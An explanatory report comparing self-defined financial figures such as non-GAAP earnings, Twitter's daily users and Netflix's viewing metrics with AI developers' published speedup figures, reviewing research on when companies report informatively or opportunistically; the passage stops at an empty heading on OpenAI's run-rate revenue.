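# Unaudited performance figures in finance as a precedent for AI speedup figures

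## What is an unaudited performance figure, and which AI figures resemble it?

An unaudited performance figure is a number that a company publishes about its own performance, using its own definition, and that no outside auditor has checked. Adjusted earnings are the best-known example, and daily user counts are another. AI developers now publish figures of the same kind, such as the share of their code that AI writes, or how many times more their staff produce with AI than without it. In this report, a speedup figure is any number an AI developer publishes on how far AI automates or accelerates the developer's own research and engineering.

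For more than two decades, regulators and accounting researchers have watched companies define their own financial figures. AI speedup figures are much newer, and few people have studied them. The history of the financial figures may help predict how the AI figures will develop, or the two may differ too much for the comparison to be useful.

### What an auditor checks

Publicly traded US companies prepare their financial statements under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), a common set of rules on matters such as when a sale becomes revenue and how to spread the cost of a machine over its working life. Management writes the statements, and an independent auditor then tests them and gives an opinion on whether, taken as a whole, they are presented fairly under those rules. *AS 1000*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the audit standards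 for these companies, requires the auditor to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the statements contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Reasonable assurance is a high level of assurance, short of certainty. An audited profit can still be wrong, but the company did not write the definition of profit, and someone outside the company had a duty to look for mistakes.

Auditors have less responsibility for figures outside the financial statements. Companies often put their adjusted earnings and user counts in the management commentary of the annual report. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2710 ARM Amendment* (2017), the auditor reads this commentary and considers whether it is materially inconsistent with the financial statements, but has no obligation to corroborate it. An auditor who finds an inconsistency can ask for a correction and, if the company refuses, can withdraw from the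 audit. But this reading is unlikely to catch a false claim of 50 million daily users, because the claim wouldn't contradict anything in an income statement. Auditors do even less with press releases announcing quarterly earnings. They give no assurance on these releases and typically perform no procedures on them, according to *The Role of Auditors in Non-GAAP Financial Measures and Key Performance Indicators* (2020), a guide from the Center for Audit Quality, a US policy body for the audit profession.

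### Two kinds of self-defined figure

A non-GAAP measure is a financial figure that a company makes by adding items to a GAAP figure or removing items from it. The legal definition, which FindLaw reproduces, covers past and future performance, financial position and cash flow. An exclusion is a cost or gain that the company leaves out. A reconciliation is a table that shows, line by line, how to get from the company's figure to the closest GAAP one. Regulation G, a 2003 US rule, requires a reconciliation from public companies that disclose non-GAAP measures.

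A key performance indicator (KPI) is a figure managers use to see how the business is doing, and it often has no GAAP counterpart. Examples in guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, include monthly active users, sales per square foot, staff turnover and the number of data breaches (Federal Register, 2020). In a footnote relevant to the AI comparison, the SEC says it does not treat operating counts, such as subscribers or units sold, as non-GAAP measures. The duty to reconcile therefore does not apply to them, and it is hard to see how it could, since there is no GAAP figure for subscribers.

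Companies have good reasons to publish both kinds. Managers use them internally, analysts ask for them, and GAAP profit can include one-time events that make next year's results harder to forecast. But the Center for Audit Quality notes that non-GAAP measures can also affect pay, which gives the people who choose the definition a stake in the result. By the Center's count, 94 percent of S&P 500 companies used at least one non-GAAP measure in their earnings releases for the first quarter of 2020. Black, Christensen and colleagues (2018), in *Non-GAAP reporting*, record that the SEC and the US and international accounting standard-setters had all recently asked whether such measures mislead investors.

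### How a loss of 10 becomes a profit of 7

Take an invented software company with a GAAP loss of 10 million dollars. It publishes an adjusted profit of 7 million and, as the rule requires, a reconciliation (leaving tax aside):

| Line | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| GAAP net loss | −10 |
| Add back pay in company stock | +8 |
| Add back restructuring costs | +5 |
| Add back amortisation of acquired assets | +4 |
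| Adjusted profit | 7 |

The amortisation is the easiest of the three exclusions to defend. The company bought a competitor some years ago, and GAAP requires it to charge part of the price of that competitor's patents and customer lists against profit each year. The charge recurs, but the company paid the cash long ago, and a company that had built the same customer list itself would show no such charge. Excluding it makes the two companies easier to compare. The defence is weaker if the company grows mainly by buying others, because it must keep buying them to grow, which makes the purchase prices a regular cost.

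Whether a company can reasonably exclude the 5 million restructuring charge depends on its history. If it closed an office for the first time in ten years, excluding the charge helps an investor forecast next year. If it booked 4 million last year and 6 million the year before, restructuring is a normal cost of running the company. The SEC's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021), a set of staff interpretations, counts an operating expense as recurring even if it occurs only occasionally and at irregular intervals. A company also may not call a charge non-recurring in its SEC filings if a similar one occurred in the previous two years or is reasonably likely within the next two. It may still exclude such a charge under another description, provided the resulting figure does not mislead.

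Excluding stock pay is the hardest to justify. It recurs every year, and employees accept it in place of salary. Without it, the company would have to pay them about 8 million more in cash or lose some of them. Defenders correctly point out that no cash leaves the company, but existing shareholders bear the expense because each ends up owning a smaller share of it. The SEC staff's example of a potentially misleading measure is one that leaves out "normal, recurring, cash operating expenses". Stock pay is normal and recurring, but the example doesn't cover it because it isn't paid in cash.

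A sceptical reader can now recalculate the result with fewer exclusions. With only amortisation excluded, the company lost 6 million. With restructuring costs excluded as well, it lost 1 million. It shows a profit only if stock pay is also excluded, which is the hardest exclusion to justify. If the GAAP loss also included a 3 million gain from selling a building, a company that excludes unusual costs should exclude that gain too, which would reduce the adjusted profit to 4 million. The SEC staff warn that a measure can mislead if it excludes charges but keeps gains.

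Two honest companies can easily reach different figures without either making a false entry. The Center for Audit Quality gives the example of two hypothetical companies, each with a GAAP net income of $2,450 million. One reports adjusted earnings of $3,200 million and the other $3,250 million, partly because the second removes a legal settlement. Either presentation may be acceptable under SEC rules. The table protects readers by letting them put back any cost they think should not have been excluded.

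### Four kinds of speedup figure

AI developers publish four kinds of speedup figures. Code share is the percentage of new code that the developer attributes to AI. Output per engineer is the amount of code, usually in lines, that a typical engineer adds to the developer's codebase in a given time, compared with an earlier period. Self-estimated uplift is the staff's own estimate of how many times more they produce with AI than without it. Pace of progress is how fast the developer's models improve, compared with an earlier period.

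The first three appear together in *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic uses the fourth as a risk threshold. SiliconANGLE reports that the company would start to worry about AI improving itself if progress became twice as fast as it was before AI began to help.

All four figures are closer to KPIs than to adjusted earnings. They do not start from an audited number, so no reconciliation is available, and a reader who disagrees with a choice about what to count usually cannot reverse it. These choices work much like the exclusions in adjusted earnings. For example, a developer might add 1,000 lines to its codebase in a week, of which AI wrote 700, engineers typed 150, and ordinary software tools generated 150. AI's share of the code is 70 percent. Excluding the tool-generated lines, on the reasonable ground that no human would have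 typed them anyway, raises the share to 82 percent without any change in the work. This ambiguity also arises in practice, since Anthropic notes that the lines it does not credit to Claude include auto-generated code.

Every speedup figure except code share also needs a baseline, the period or condition with which the developer compares the present. Output per engineer has a recorded baseline, although lines of code are a poor unit; Anthropic itself warns that they measure quantity over quality. To estimate their own uplift, engineers have to imagine the same month without AI, which nobody has observed. Their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Anthropic asked staff about the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless. Without that condition, the answers can also include tasks that people do only because AI has made them easy, many of which may be worth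 little.

There is also a gap between a faster engineer and a faster laboratory. Suppose writing code takes 40 of every 100 hours that go into a research result, and AI makes that part five times faster. The 40 hours shrink to 8, the other 60 stay as they were, and the work takes 68 hours, which is about 1.5 times faster overall. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If p is the share of the work that speeds up and s is how many times faster it gets, then

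overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

In this example, the overall speedup can never exceed 1.7, however large s becomes. Anthropic reports that it has already seen this effect, with human review of code as the new bottleneck. A developer could therefore publish a large and accurate output figure while its research moved only somewhat faster.

Pace of progress avoids this problem because it concerns the end result. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to calculate it, which is to compare the computation a model needs to reach a fixed test score with the computation needed a year earlier. If a model needs half as much, efficiency has doubled. The calculation doesn't identify the cause. Models may be improving faster because AI is doing research, or because the company hired more people and bought more chips.

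### Who reads the figures

Investors may take a high speedup figure as a sign that a developer will stay ahead. The figure also serves as advertising to customers, since several developers sell the same coding tools that their engineers use, and recruits can take it as a sign that one person can get a lot done there. Chan and colleagues expect companies to report selectively on a related type of evidence, the scores of AI systems on research tasks. They think companies with strong results will probably share them for marketing and recruiting, while weak results may go unreported.

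Regulators want such numbers for other purposes. Chan and colleagues mention deciding what developers should have to report and whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research. People worried about loss of control treat a speedup figure as a warning of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor faster than humans can check the work. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign policy institute, published a commentary that used Anthropic's output per engineer as evidence of astonishing acceleration and argued that Anthropic had understated the risks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, questioned the sample size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report.

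High adjusted earnings alarm hardly anyone, but the same AI speedup figure can please a shareholder and frighten a regulator. A developer might therefore want to overstate the figure or understate it, and its incentive is less obvious than that of a company reporting earnings.

### Inflation, redefinition, standardisation

The suspicion that speedup figures will go the way of self-defined financial figures contains three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

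Inflation means that published figures are higher than the true values. A single high figure proves little, because any estimate can be wrong. Good evidence would be outside measurements of the same quantities, on comparable staff and tasks at about the same time, that came out lower across several figures or developers. In finance, the matching signs would be exclusions that remove costs far more often than gains, and "one-time" costs that return the next year. A developer may also publish an accurate count of lines of code, with a caveat, that others repeat as a measure of productivity. In that case the people repeating the count are responsible for the inflation, but the developer is responsible too if it presents the count as a measure of speed.

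Redefinition means changing what a figure measures while keeping its name. A developer might start counting experimental scripts as code, switch to a slower baseline period, or drop one figure and promote another. Some changes are improvements, and the SEC's guidance on KPIs in the Federal Register offers a usable test for telling them from the rest. Under this guidance, a company that changes its method should consider disclosing what changed, why, and how the change affects current and earlier figures. It may also need to recalculate the earlier figures using the new method. An undisclosed change that makes the results look better would be strong evidence of redefinition, while recalculating the earlier figures would count against it.

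Standardisation means that developers come to use one definition that none of them can alter alone. The 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues propose will become a standard only if competing developers report them on the same terms and at regular intervals, including when the numbers look bad. A rule that compels publication, or an outside party with enough access to recompute the figures, would be stronger evidence of standardisation.

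The three can come in a different order. Figures can become inflated without anyone changing a definition, and a government could impose common definitions before anyone shows that the existing figures are too high.

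## Do self-defined earnings inform investors or mislead them?

Managers who publish non-GAAP earnings usually say they want to show core performance, the profit the continuing business is likely to earn again. Regulators worry that some managers just want their results to look better. Researchers have found it hard to tell these motives apart, because in most quarters both lead to the same figure.

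Suppose a manufacturer earns 100 million dollars from its normal business and loses 30 million when a warehouse burns down. Its GAAP profit is 70 million. A manager might exclude the fire and report 100 million to help investors forecast next year accurately, or only to make the company look better. Investors couldn't tell which from the press release.

Counting exclusions doesn't help much either. Companies exclude far more costs than gains, partly because GAAP itself makes one-off costs more common, as Curtis, McVay and Whipple (2014) point out in *The Disclosure of Non-GAAP Earnings Information in the Presence of Transitory Gains*. A company must book a probable contingent loss, such as from a lawsuit it will probably lose, but may not book a contingent gain, even a probable one, so an honest manager who removed every one-off item would still remove mostly costs.

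### What managers do with a one-off gain

Curtis and colleagues separated the two motives by studying quarters with a one-off gain, when each motive would lead a manager to report a different figure. If the manufacturer had sold its warehouse at a gain of 30 million, its GAAP profit would be 130 million. A manager who wants to inform investors would point out the gain and report 100 million, while one who wants to look good would announce 130 million and say little about the sale.

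The sample covers 1,920 firm-quarters (one company in one quarter) from 2004 to 2009, each with an after-tax gain of at least one cent per share, and excludes financial firms and utilities. The researchers read the earnings press release for each firm-quarter and classed it as informative if it gave either earnings per share without the gain or the gain's effect per share, and also mentioned the gain within ten sentences of the first GAAP per-share figure.

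Therma-Wave, a maker of measuring equipment, met this standard in July 2005. It announced a profit of 7 cents per share and immediately disclosed a gain of about 23 cents from selling a product line, so readers could see that the rest of the business had lost 16 cents. Louisiana-Pacific, a building materials company, did not meet it in 2006, because it gave a figure excluding its gain only at the bottom of the third page. The researchers classed 47 percent of the releases as informative and 53 percent as opaque.

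An opaque release isn't necessarily a dishonest one, since some companies never publish adjusted figures of any kind. The researchers therefore looked for companies in the sample that also had a one-off loss of similar size within four quarters of the gain. They found 202 such pairs:

| | Highlighted the gain | Did not highlight the gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Highlighted the loss** | 76 (37.6%) | 55 (27.2%) |
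| **Did not highlight the loss** | 20 (9.9%) | 51 (25.2%) |

Curtis and colleagues call the 55 cases in the top right opportunistic, because these companies explained a one-off item only when doing so made them look better. The 76 consistent companies outnumber them by a statistically significant margin. The researchers conclude that informing investors is the more common motive, but that a substantial minority of companies is opportunistic.

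That minority could be larger or smaller than 27 percent. Of the 131 companies that highlighted their loss, 42 percent did not highlight their gain. But some companies are just inconsistent. If inconsistency explained everything, about as many companies would have highlighted only the gain as only the loss. Instead, 20 highlighted only the gain and 55 only the loss. Treating 20 of the 55 as accidental leaves 35, or 17 percent of the pairs. The sample also leaves out any gain whose one-off nature managers hid even in the company's full quarterly or annual report, because the researchers used those reports to identify the gains. And it doesn't cover recurring costs such as stock pay, which are now the more contentious exclusions.

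### How investors respond

Opaque releases affected share prices. When a company highlighted a one-off gain, its share price did not respond to the gain, either at the announcement or when the full report came out about two weeks later. When the release was opaque, the three-day return at the announcement was about 2.1 percentage points higher for the largest gains than for the smallest, and about 1.2 points of that difference reversed when the full report appeared. Investors seem to have mistaken part of the gain for lasting profit, even though 84 percent of the opaque releases gave its dollar amount somewhere in the text.

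Allee, Bhattacharya and colleagues, in *Pro Forma Disclosure and Investor Sophistication*, found that less sophisticated investors relied more on the adjusted figure when it came before the GAAP figure in the press release. The order did not affect how more sophisticated investors traded.

A larger group of studies examines which figure investors generally follow. They usually measure the percentage change in a share price for an earnings surprise worth 1 percent of that price. The surprise is the difference between what the company reports and what analysts forecast.

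Bradshaw and Sloan (2002), in *GAAP versus The Street*, applied this method to the years 1992 to 1997. Their non-GAAP figure was Street earnings, which are earnings as analysts define them, taken from the I/B/E/S database. The response was 1.82 to a Street surprise and 0.96 to a GAAP surprise. With both surprises in the same model, the gap widened to 1.35 against 0.44. They concluded that Street earnings had displaced GAAP earnings as a primary determinant of share prices. They also found a very strong bias towards Street figures that exceeded the GAAP ones.

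However, Street earnings aren't always the figures that managers announce. Bhattacharya, Black and colleagues (2003), in *Assessing the Relative Informativeness and Permanence of Pro Forma Earnings and GAAP Operating Earnings*, collected 1,149 press releases from January 1998 to December 2000 and found a significant difference between managers' own numbers and those in I/B/E/S. Over the three days around the announcement, they measured a response of 2.07 to a surprise in the managers' non-GAAP numbers and 0.11 to a GAAP surprise. Analysts also revised their forecasts for the next quarter as if the non-GAAP figure were the more lasting one.

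Both studies had a known weakness, which was that they used the same analysts' forecast to calculate the GAAP and non-GAAP surprises, although analysts were mostly forecasting the adjusted figure. *Another Look at GAAP versus The Street* (2006) raised the possibility that this mismatch, rather than any change in investors' habits, may have produced Bradshaw and Sloan's result. Databases later began to carry separate GAAP forecasts. Bradshaw, Christensen and colleagues used these in *Analysts' GAAP earnings forecasts and their implications for accounting research* (2018) and calculated that the older GAAP surprises had contained 37 percent measurement error. After correcting it, they still found that investors clearly preferred non-GAAP earnings.

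Christensen, Lewis-Western and colleagues (2025) object to the question itself in *Do we really know what we think we know about investors' reliance*. They reproduce the old pattern, as the last row of this table shows, but argue that researchers have misinterpreted it.

| Study | Years | Response to non-GAAP surprise | Response to GAAP surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradshaw and Sloan | 1992–1997 | 1.82 | 0.96 |
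| Bhattacharya and colleagues | 1998–2000 | 2.07 | 0.11 |
| Bradshaw and colleagues | 2003–2015 | 1.68 | 0.36 |
| Christensen and colleagues | 2003–2020 | 1.86 | 0.10 |

Their objection starts from an identity:

GAAP earnings = non-GAAP earnings − excluded costs (net of excluded gains).

Any two of GAAP earnings, non-GAAP earnings and exclusions determine the third. If a researcher holds non-GAAP earnings constant and lets GAAP earnings rise, the extra income must be income the company excluded. The coefficient then measures the response to excluded income, so calling it the response to GAAP earnings is misleading. Testing GAAP surprises alone does not avoid the problem, because large GAAP surprises consist almost entirely of items that companies exclude. In the 2025 data, the correlation between GAAP surprises and surprises in exclusions is −0.99. The response to a GAAP surprise is 0.10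 when tested alone and 1.84 when exclusions are held constant.

Christensen and colleagues therefore estimated three narrower responses, using 55,917 firm-quarters from 4,046 companies. In each case the surprise is worth 1 percent of the company's market value:

- If the company earns more than expected and counts the extra income in both figures, the share price rises by 1.76 percent.
- If the company earns more than expected but excludes the extra income from its non-GAAP figure, the price rises by 0.02 percent.
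- If GAAP earnings match the forecast but the company excludes more costs than expected, so that only the non-GAAP figure rises, the price rises by 1.74 percent.

The authors take this as evidence that investors use the two figures together, and that regulators may have less to fear from overreliance on non-GAAP earnings than they thought. The last of the three results is that a company gains almost as much from reclassifying a dollar of cost as from earning another dollar. That is reasonable if managers generally exclude the right costs, and the authors suggest that investors believe they do. But investors would also respond this way if they simply accepted whatever managers told them.

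The paper's tests on analysts don't settle this. Analysts' revisions follow the same pattern, but analysts are revising forecasts of non-GAAP earnings, so they have good reason to ignore excluded items whatever those items are worth. Separate estimates for individual companies are slightly more informative. For 81 percent of companies, investors responded about equally to extra included income and extra exclusions. For 6.7 percent, they responded significantly more to the exclusions, which implies that the price fell when the company had unexpected income and excluded it. The paper conjectures that investors distrust these companies' exclusions, though with so many separate tests some of these results will be due to chance.

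### Do the excluded costs come back?

Share prices show what investors believe about exclusions. Researchers test whether those beliefs are right by checking what happens to the excluded costs afterwards. If a cost was a one-off, it should not help predict next year's earnings.

Ashby, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade Later*, ran this test on about 230,000 firm-quarters from 2003 to 2023. They estimated how well current non-GAAP earnings and current exclusions predict operating earnings over the next four quarters. The coefficient is 0 if an item does not recur and 4 if it recurs in full every quarter. For 2013 to 2023, it was 2.84 for non-GAAP earnings and 0.64 for exclusions, so a dollar of excluded cost was associated with 64 cents less in operating earnings over the following year.

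Part of that 64 cents is unsurprising, because managers defend excluding stock pay and amortisation as non-cash costs, not as one-offs. Future cash flow is a fairer test of that argument, and there the coefficients were 2.56 for non-GAAP earnings and 0.27 for exclusions. Depending on the measure, the items managers keep are between 4.4 and 9.4 times as persistent as those they remove. Managers are mostly sorting the items correctly, but the excluded costs still matter, and their persistence has more than doubled since the decade to 2012.

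Investors may not be giving these costs enough weight. In the 2025 study, prices responded about 1 percent as strongly to excluded income as to included income. In the 2026 estimates, exclusions carried 11 to 22 percent as much information about the next year as non-GAAP earnings. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different years, and because the exclusions that surprise investors are probably less likely to recur than stock pay, which investors can anticipate. But Ashby and colleagues also conclude that readers should now place more weight on exclusions than they used to.

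The practice has stopped spreading. Among US companies in the 2026 study, the share publishing non-GAAP earnings per share rose steeply from 2003 to 2015, fell after the SEC tightened its guidance in 2016, and has settled at around 43 percent. In 2023, 58 percent of large companies published such figures, compared with 20 percent of small ones. Other counts are higher because they cover more kinds of measure or only the biggest companies. In *Implicit Non-GAAP Earnings Guidance*, Kolev, Rodriguez-Vazquez and Wu (2025) cite figures showing that 53 percent of all companies that file with the SEC and 85 percent of the S&P 500 published some kind of non-GAAP metric in 2022.

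The median total exclusion doubled from 11 cents per share in 2013 to 22 cents in 2023. Rising profits explain some of this increase, since average GAAP earnings per share were about 40 percent higher in the later decade than in the earlier one. But exclusions of recurring costs grew fastest, from 6 cents to 13. By 2023, 89 percent of managers' non-GAAP figures excluded some recurring item, compared with 68 percent in 2003. Ashby and colleagues also read the reconciliations for a random sample of 550 firm-quarters. In the later years, the most common exclusions were amortisation of acquired assets (38.5 percent), restructuring (34.6 percent) and stock pay (34.3 percent). In the earlier years, the largest exclusions were mostly irregular items such as goodwill write-downs and legal settlements.

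Analysts provide some outside check on companies' adjusted earnings because they decide independently which costs to leave out of Street earnings. When either side adjusts, the company now does so without a matching adjustment from analysts in 5.4 percent of cases, down from 13.6 percent. The costs excluded in those cases are the most likely to recur, so the decline is an improvement. However, the costs that analysts exclude have also become more likely to recur. Closer agreement between managers and analysts could mean that managers have become more careful or that analysts have become less strict.

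### Reaching the forecast

Managers should have the strongest motive to make earnings look better when a small change in the figure has a large effect. Analysts' forecasts create that situation, because investors and the press treat earnings one cent below the forecast as a miss. *A Rating System to Evaluate Non-GAAP Exclusion Quality* (Dechow, Loh and Wang, 2023) cites *Do managers define non-GAAP earnings to meet or beat analyst forecasts?* (Doyle, Jennings and Soliman, 2013) among the studies that conclude exclusions are opportunistic.

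Besides publishing a non-GAAP figure, managers can try to reach a forecast by cutting or delaying spending, or by choosing favourable accounting estimates within GAAP. In *The Relation Between Earnings Management and Non-GAAP Reporting*, Black, Christensen and colleagues (2017) found that companies that reached the forecast in these other ways were significantly less likely to publish a non-GAAP figure, while those that tried them and still just missed were significantly more likely to publish one. It is difficult to explain this pattern by a wish to inform investors, because their need for a core earnings figure does not depend on whether the company has just missed a forecast. A non-GAAP adjustment also costs the company little and can be made after the quarter ends, when it is too late to cut spending.

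Dechow and her co-authors rated the quality of each type of exclusion from 1 (low) to 5 (high), based on whether the cost recurs, whether it is a normal part of running the business, and whether it matters for valuing the company. Excluding interest expense rates low, for example, while excluding losses from discontinued operations rates high. They averaged the ratings for each S&P 500 company that reported non-GAAP earnings between 2013 and 2017, giving larger exclusions more weight. The average score was 2.7, and the median company's exclusions came to about 39 percent of its GAAP earnings. Both numbers probably make companies look worse than their main adjusted figure would, because the researchers chose each company's most aggressive measure.

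The study looked at companies that met a forecast by their own definition of earnings but missed it by the definition analysts used. Companies with lower-quality exclusions were more likely to be in this position, after controlling for other differences. Companies in this position were also younger and had faster past sales growth, stronger past share prices, more debt and more stock-based pay for executives. The study's explanation is that investors already expected a lot from them.

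Some evidence is against the view that managers mislead investors to reach forecasts. Bradshaw and colleagues concluded that when companies used unexpected exclusions to reach a forecast, the excluded items really were transitory. In the sample of one-off gains, the gain made the difference between missing and reaching the forecast in 25.8 percent of the opaque releases and 27.7 percent of the informative ones, so managers were not noticeably less open about the gain when it mattered most. The comparison has no controls, but it should still count against the idea that forecasts drive most disclosure choices.

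Loss-making companies are a harder case, and Leung and Veenman studied them separately in 2018. They are common among companies that report non-GAAP earnings. In the 2025 study, 26 percent of the 55,917 firm-quarters had a GAAP loss. A loss enlarged by write-downs is a poor guide to next year's results, so an adjusted figure can be especially useful. Curtis and colleagues cite earlier studies that found non-GAAP earnings most informative where GAAP earnings were least informative. But a company with a loss also has more to gain from a flattering figure, and Black and colleagues found in their 2017 paper that poor operating performance made aggressive non-GAAP reporting more likely. The motives to inform and to flatter both become stronger as results get worse, so a large adjustment by a loss-making company doesn't show which motive led to it.

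### Do companies keep changing the definition?

Black, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Non-GAAP Earnings*, tested whether companies that define their own earnings change the definition when it becomes inconvenient. Companies seldom changed what they excluded from one year to the next, and when they did, the new figure was generally more informative about core performance.

The same study found that self-defined earnings were more comparable across companies than GAAP earnings. Similar companies take one-off charges in different years, so removing those charges makes their underlying businesses easier to compare. Even when a company departed from the definition common in its sector, the result usually described its own operations better.

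Other evidence on consistency is less clear. Dechow and colleagues found that just over 44 percent of companies stayed in the same quality category for two consecutive years, which they regard as consistent reporting, although more than half of the companies changed category. A company's score can change even if its definition doesn't, because a large write-down in one year alters the weights. On differences between companies, the 2026 study found that more than a third of firm-quarters included at least one exclusion too unusual to fit a common category.

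A consistent definition of earnings can still mislead investors. If a company has excluded stock pay from its earnings every year since 2013 but now pays its staff twice as much in stock, its adjusted profit has moved further from its GAAP profit. Much of the growth in exclusions could have happened this way, and someone looking only for changed definitions would miss it.

### The average company and the minority

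The evidence suggests that the average company reports non-GAAP earnings to inform investors rather than mislead them. These earnings predict later performance far better than the excluded items do, and the companies that consistently explain their one-off items outnumber those that do so only when it suits them. This conclusion is weaker for recent years than for the 2000s, because companies now exclude more costs that recur. It also applies only to prediction. A figure that leaves out stock pay every year can predict next year's adjusted profit very well and still overstate what shareholders have earned.

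A minority of companies do act opportunistically, but the size of that minority is uncertain. The estimate of 27 percent comes from 202 pairs in the 2000s, and no comparable test exists for recurring costs, because there is seldom a matching gain to exclude. The studies agree more on when to be suspicious, which is when a company has just missed a forecast, has poor results, or is young and expected by investors to grow fast. Leading AI developers fit the last description. The test that worked best for earnings was to check whether a company still publishes the informative figure in a period when it is the less flattering one. This test may also suit speedup figures, since it needs no access to a company's records.

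## What happened to user counts and other figures with no accounting counterpart?

A company that stops publishing adjusted earnings must still publish its GAAP profit, which gives readers a rough idea of the missing figure. If it stops publishing its number of users, readers have no substitute, because no accounting rule defines a user and nobody outside the company can count them. Adjusting for a change in the definition of a user is just as hard, because user counts come with no reconciliation.

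Because these figures have no accounting counterpart, managers can define, change or retire them much more freely than adjusted earnings. Twitter and Netflix both did so with figures that investors followed closely. OpenAI's run-rate revenue is a partial exception because actual revenue exists for the same months, even if a private company doesn't have to publish it.

### Twitter's daily users

Until 2019, Twitter's main measure of its audience was monthly active users, the number of people who used the service at least once in a month. According to VentureBeat, that number fell from 330 million in the last quarter of 2017 to 326 million in the third quarter of 2018 and 321 million in the fourth. Twitter blamed new European privacy rules and its own efforts to clean up the platform.

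In the same results, Twitter introduced "monetizable daily active usage" (mDAU), a daily count of logged-in users who can see advertisements. It reported 126 million of them, which Marketing Dive notes was 9 percent more than a year earlier, while monthly users had fallen 2.7 percent. Twitter also said it would stop reporting monthly users after one more quarter. Although the new number was less than half the old one, the change made a shrinking audience look like a growing one, and investors in a young internet company tend to care more about growth than size.

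The finance chief, Ned Segal, said Twitter wanted investors to focus on one metric that reflected daily value to users and the revenue from it. The title of AdExchanger's article, *MAUs Are Falling, And Twitter’s Going To Stop Reporting On Them*, suggests a less generous explanation, that Twitter was dropping the monthly figure because it was falling. Segal's reason is a good one, since advertisers pay only for people who see their ads, but it applied equally a year earlier, when Twitter was already promoting daily use and refusing to disclose the number of daily users. Morris (2018) reported that Twitter announced 12 percent growth in daily users, its fifth double-digit increase in a row. Some analysts called the claim relatively meaningless.

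Twitter handled the disclosure in 2019 better than the timing. Readers had both measures for two quarters, and Twitter must have recalculated at least the previous year on the new basis to give a growth rate, so readers could see how the switch affected the trend.

Twitter (2022) reported that it had overstated its monetizable daily active users (mDAU) from the first quarter of 2019 to the last quarter of 2021. In March 2019 it had let people link several accounts and switch between them, and it counted every linked account as active when someone took an action on the main one. Twitter published corrected counts back to the end of 2020 but no longer had the data to go further. Search Engine Journal puts the excess at 1.4 to 1.9 million users per quarter, less than 1 percent of the 229 million that Twitter reported in early 2022.

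An error that small barely affects the growth rate, and there is no sign that it was deliberate. It lasted three years, which is more worrying, and outsiders had no way to find it because it depended on how Twitter's own systems treated linked accounts. Twitter had already admitted in 2017 to overcounting monthly users by 1 to 2 million (Nairametrics, 2022).

### What counts as a view on Netflix

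Netflix has measured the popularity of its films and series in four ways. At first it counted an account as a viewer if the account had watched at least 70 percent of a film or of one episode. Fortune (2019) reported that more than 80 million households had watched *Bird Box* by this definition. In January 2020 Netflix lowered the threshold to two minutes. In 2021 it switched to total hours viewed, and in 2023 to "views", which are hours viewed divided by running time.

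Suppose 10 million accounts start a 100-minute film. Four million watch all of it, 2 million watch half, and 4 million give up after five minutes. The same audience produces these results:

| Definition | Result |
|---|---|
| Watched at least 70 percent | 4 million accounts |
| Watched at least two minutes | 10 million accounts |
| Hours viewed | 8.7 million hours |
| Hours divided by running time | 5.2 million views |

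The two-minute rule is the most flattering of the three that count viewers or views, because people who abandon the film count in full. Next TV's *Netflix Cuts Definition of a 'View' Down to 2 Minutes* calculated that the threshold for Martin Scorsese's 209-minute *The Irishman* fell from 146 minutes to two. Netflix said it changed the rule because its titles now varied so much in length that 70 percent meant very different things for different titles. That objection is fair, but a threshold of 30 minutes, or of half the running time for short episodes, would also have met it without counting people who gave up almost immediately.

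Netflix disclosed in its shareholder letter that the new metric was about 35 percent higher on average than the old one. Readers could use this to convert a typical figure, but not the figure for a particular title, because a film that many people abandon would gain far more than 35 percent.

The later changes are easier to defend. A viewer who leaves after two minutes adds only two minutes to a total of hours watched, and television ratings companies also measure viewing time. A long film collects more hours than a short one with the same audience, but dividing by running time removes this advantage. After each change, Netflix also ranked older titles on the new basis in its most-popular lists. In December 2023 it began publishing hours for nearly its whole catalogue twice a year. Fortune (2023) reported that Ted Sarandos, the co-chief executive, presented this as transparency towards the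 writers' and actors' unions, producers and the press. It also pointed out that the six-month window favoured shows released near its start. The series *Wednesday* ranked below one that came out in early January, because much of its audience had watched in the previous November and December.

In April 2024 Netflix announced that it would stop reporting its subscriber count each quarter from 2025, because it now sold subscriptions at several prices and an additional subscriber no longer meant a fixed amount of revenue. The count was still growing, and Netflix ended 2024 with more than 300 million subscribers after its best quarter ever for additions. This is evidence against the theory that companies drop a figure when it turns bad, although managers can also foresee a slowdown and stop reporting while the number still looks good. Netflix also said it would continue to announce major subscriber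 milestones, which are always good news.

Netflix told investors to watch engagement, meaning viewing time, instead of subscriber numbers. Managers called it "the single best indicator of member satisfaction" on the April 2024 earnings call, according to MarketBeat's (2024) transcript, and Netflix made much the same claim in 2025. Viewing time then grew slowly. Netflix's *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports growth of 1.5 percent in 2025 and 2 percent in the first half of 2026, while revenue rose 13 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Co-chief executive Greg Peters now said that not all hours "are created equal", and Tubefilter (2026) reported that Netflix would publish its viewing data once a year instead of twice. Netflix's *Q1 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) had announced an all-time high in its "primary internal quality engagement metric", which readers can't recalculate.

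Peters had a real example in live events, which bring in subscribers and revenue but few hours of viewing. Total hours were also at a record in the first half of 2026, so Netflix wasn't hiding a decline. But TheWrap's *Netflix Viewership in 2026* expected Wall Street to be wary, because reduced transparency doesn't usually inspire confidence there.

### Was OpenAI's run rate 50 billion or 70 billion dollars?

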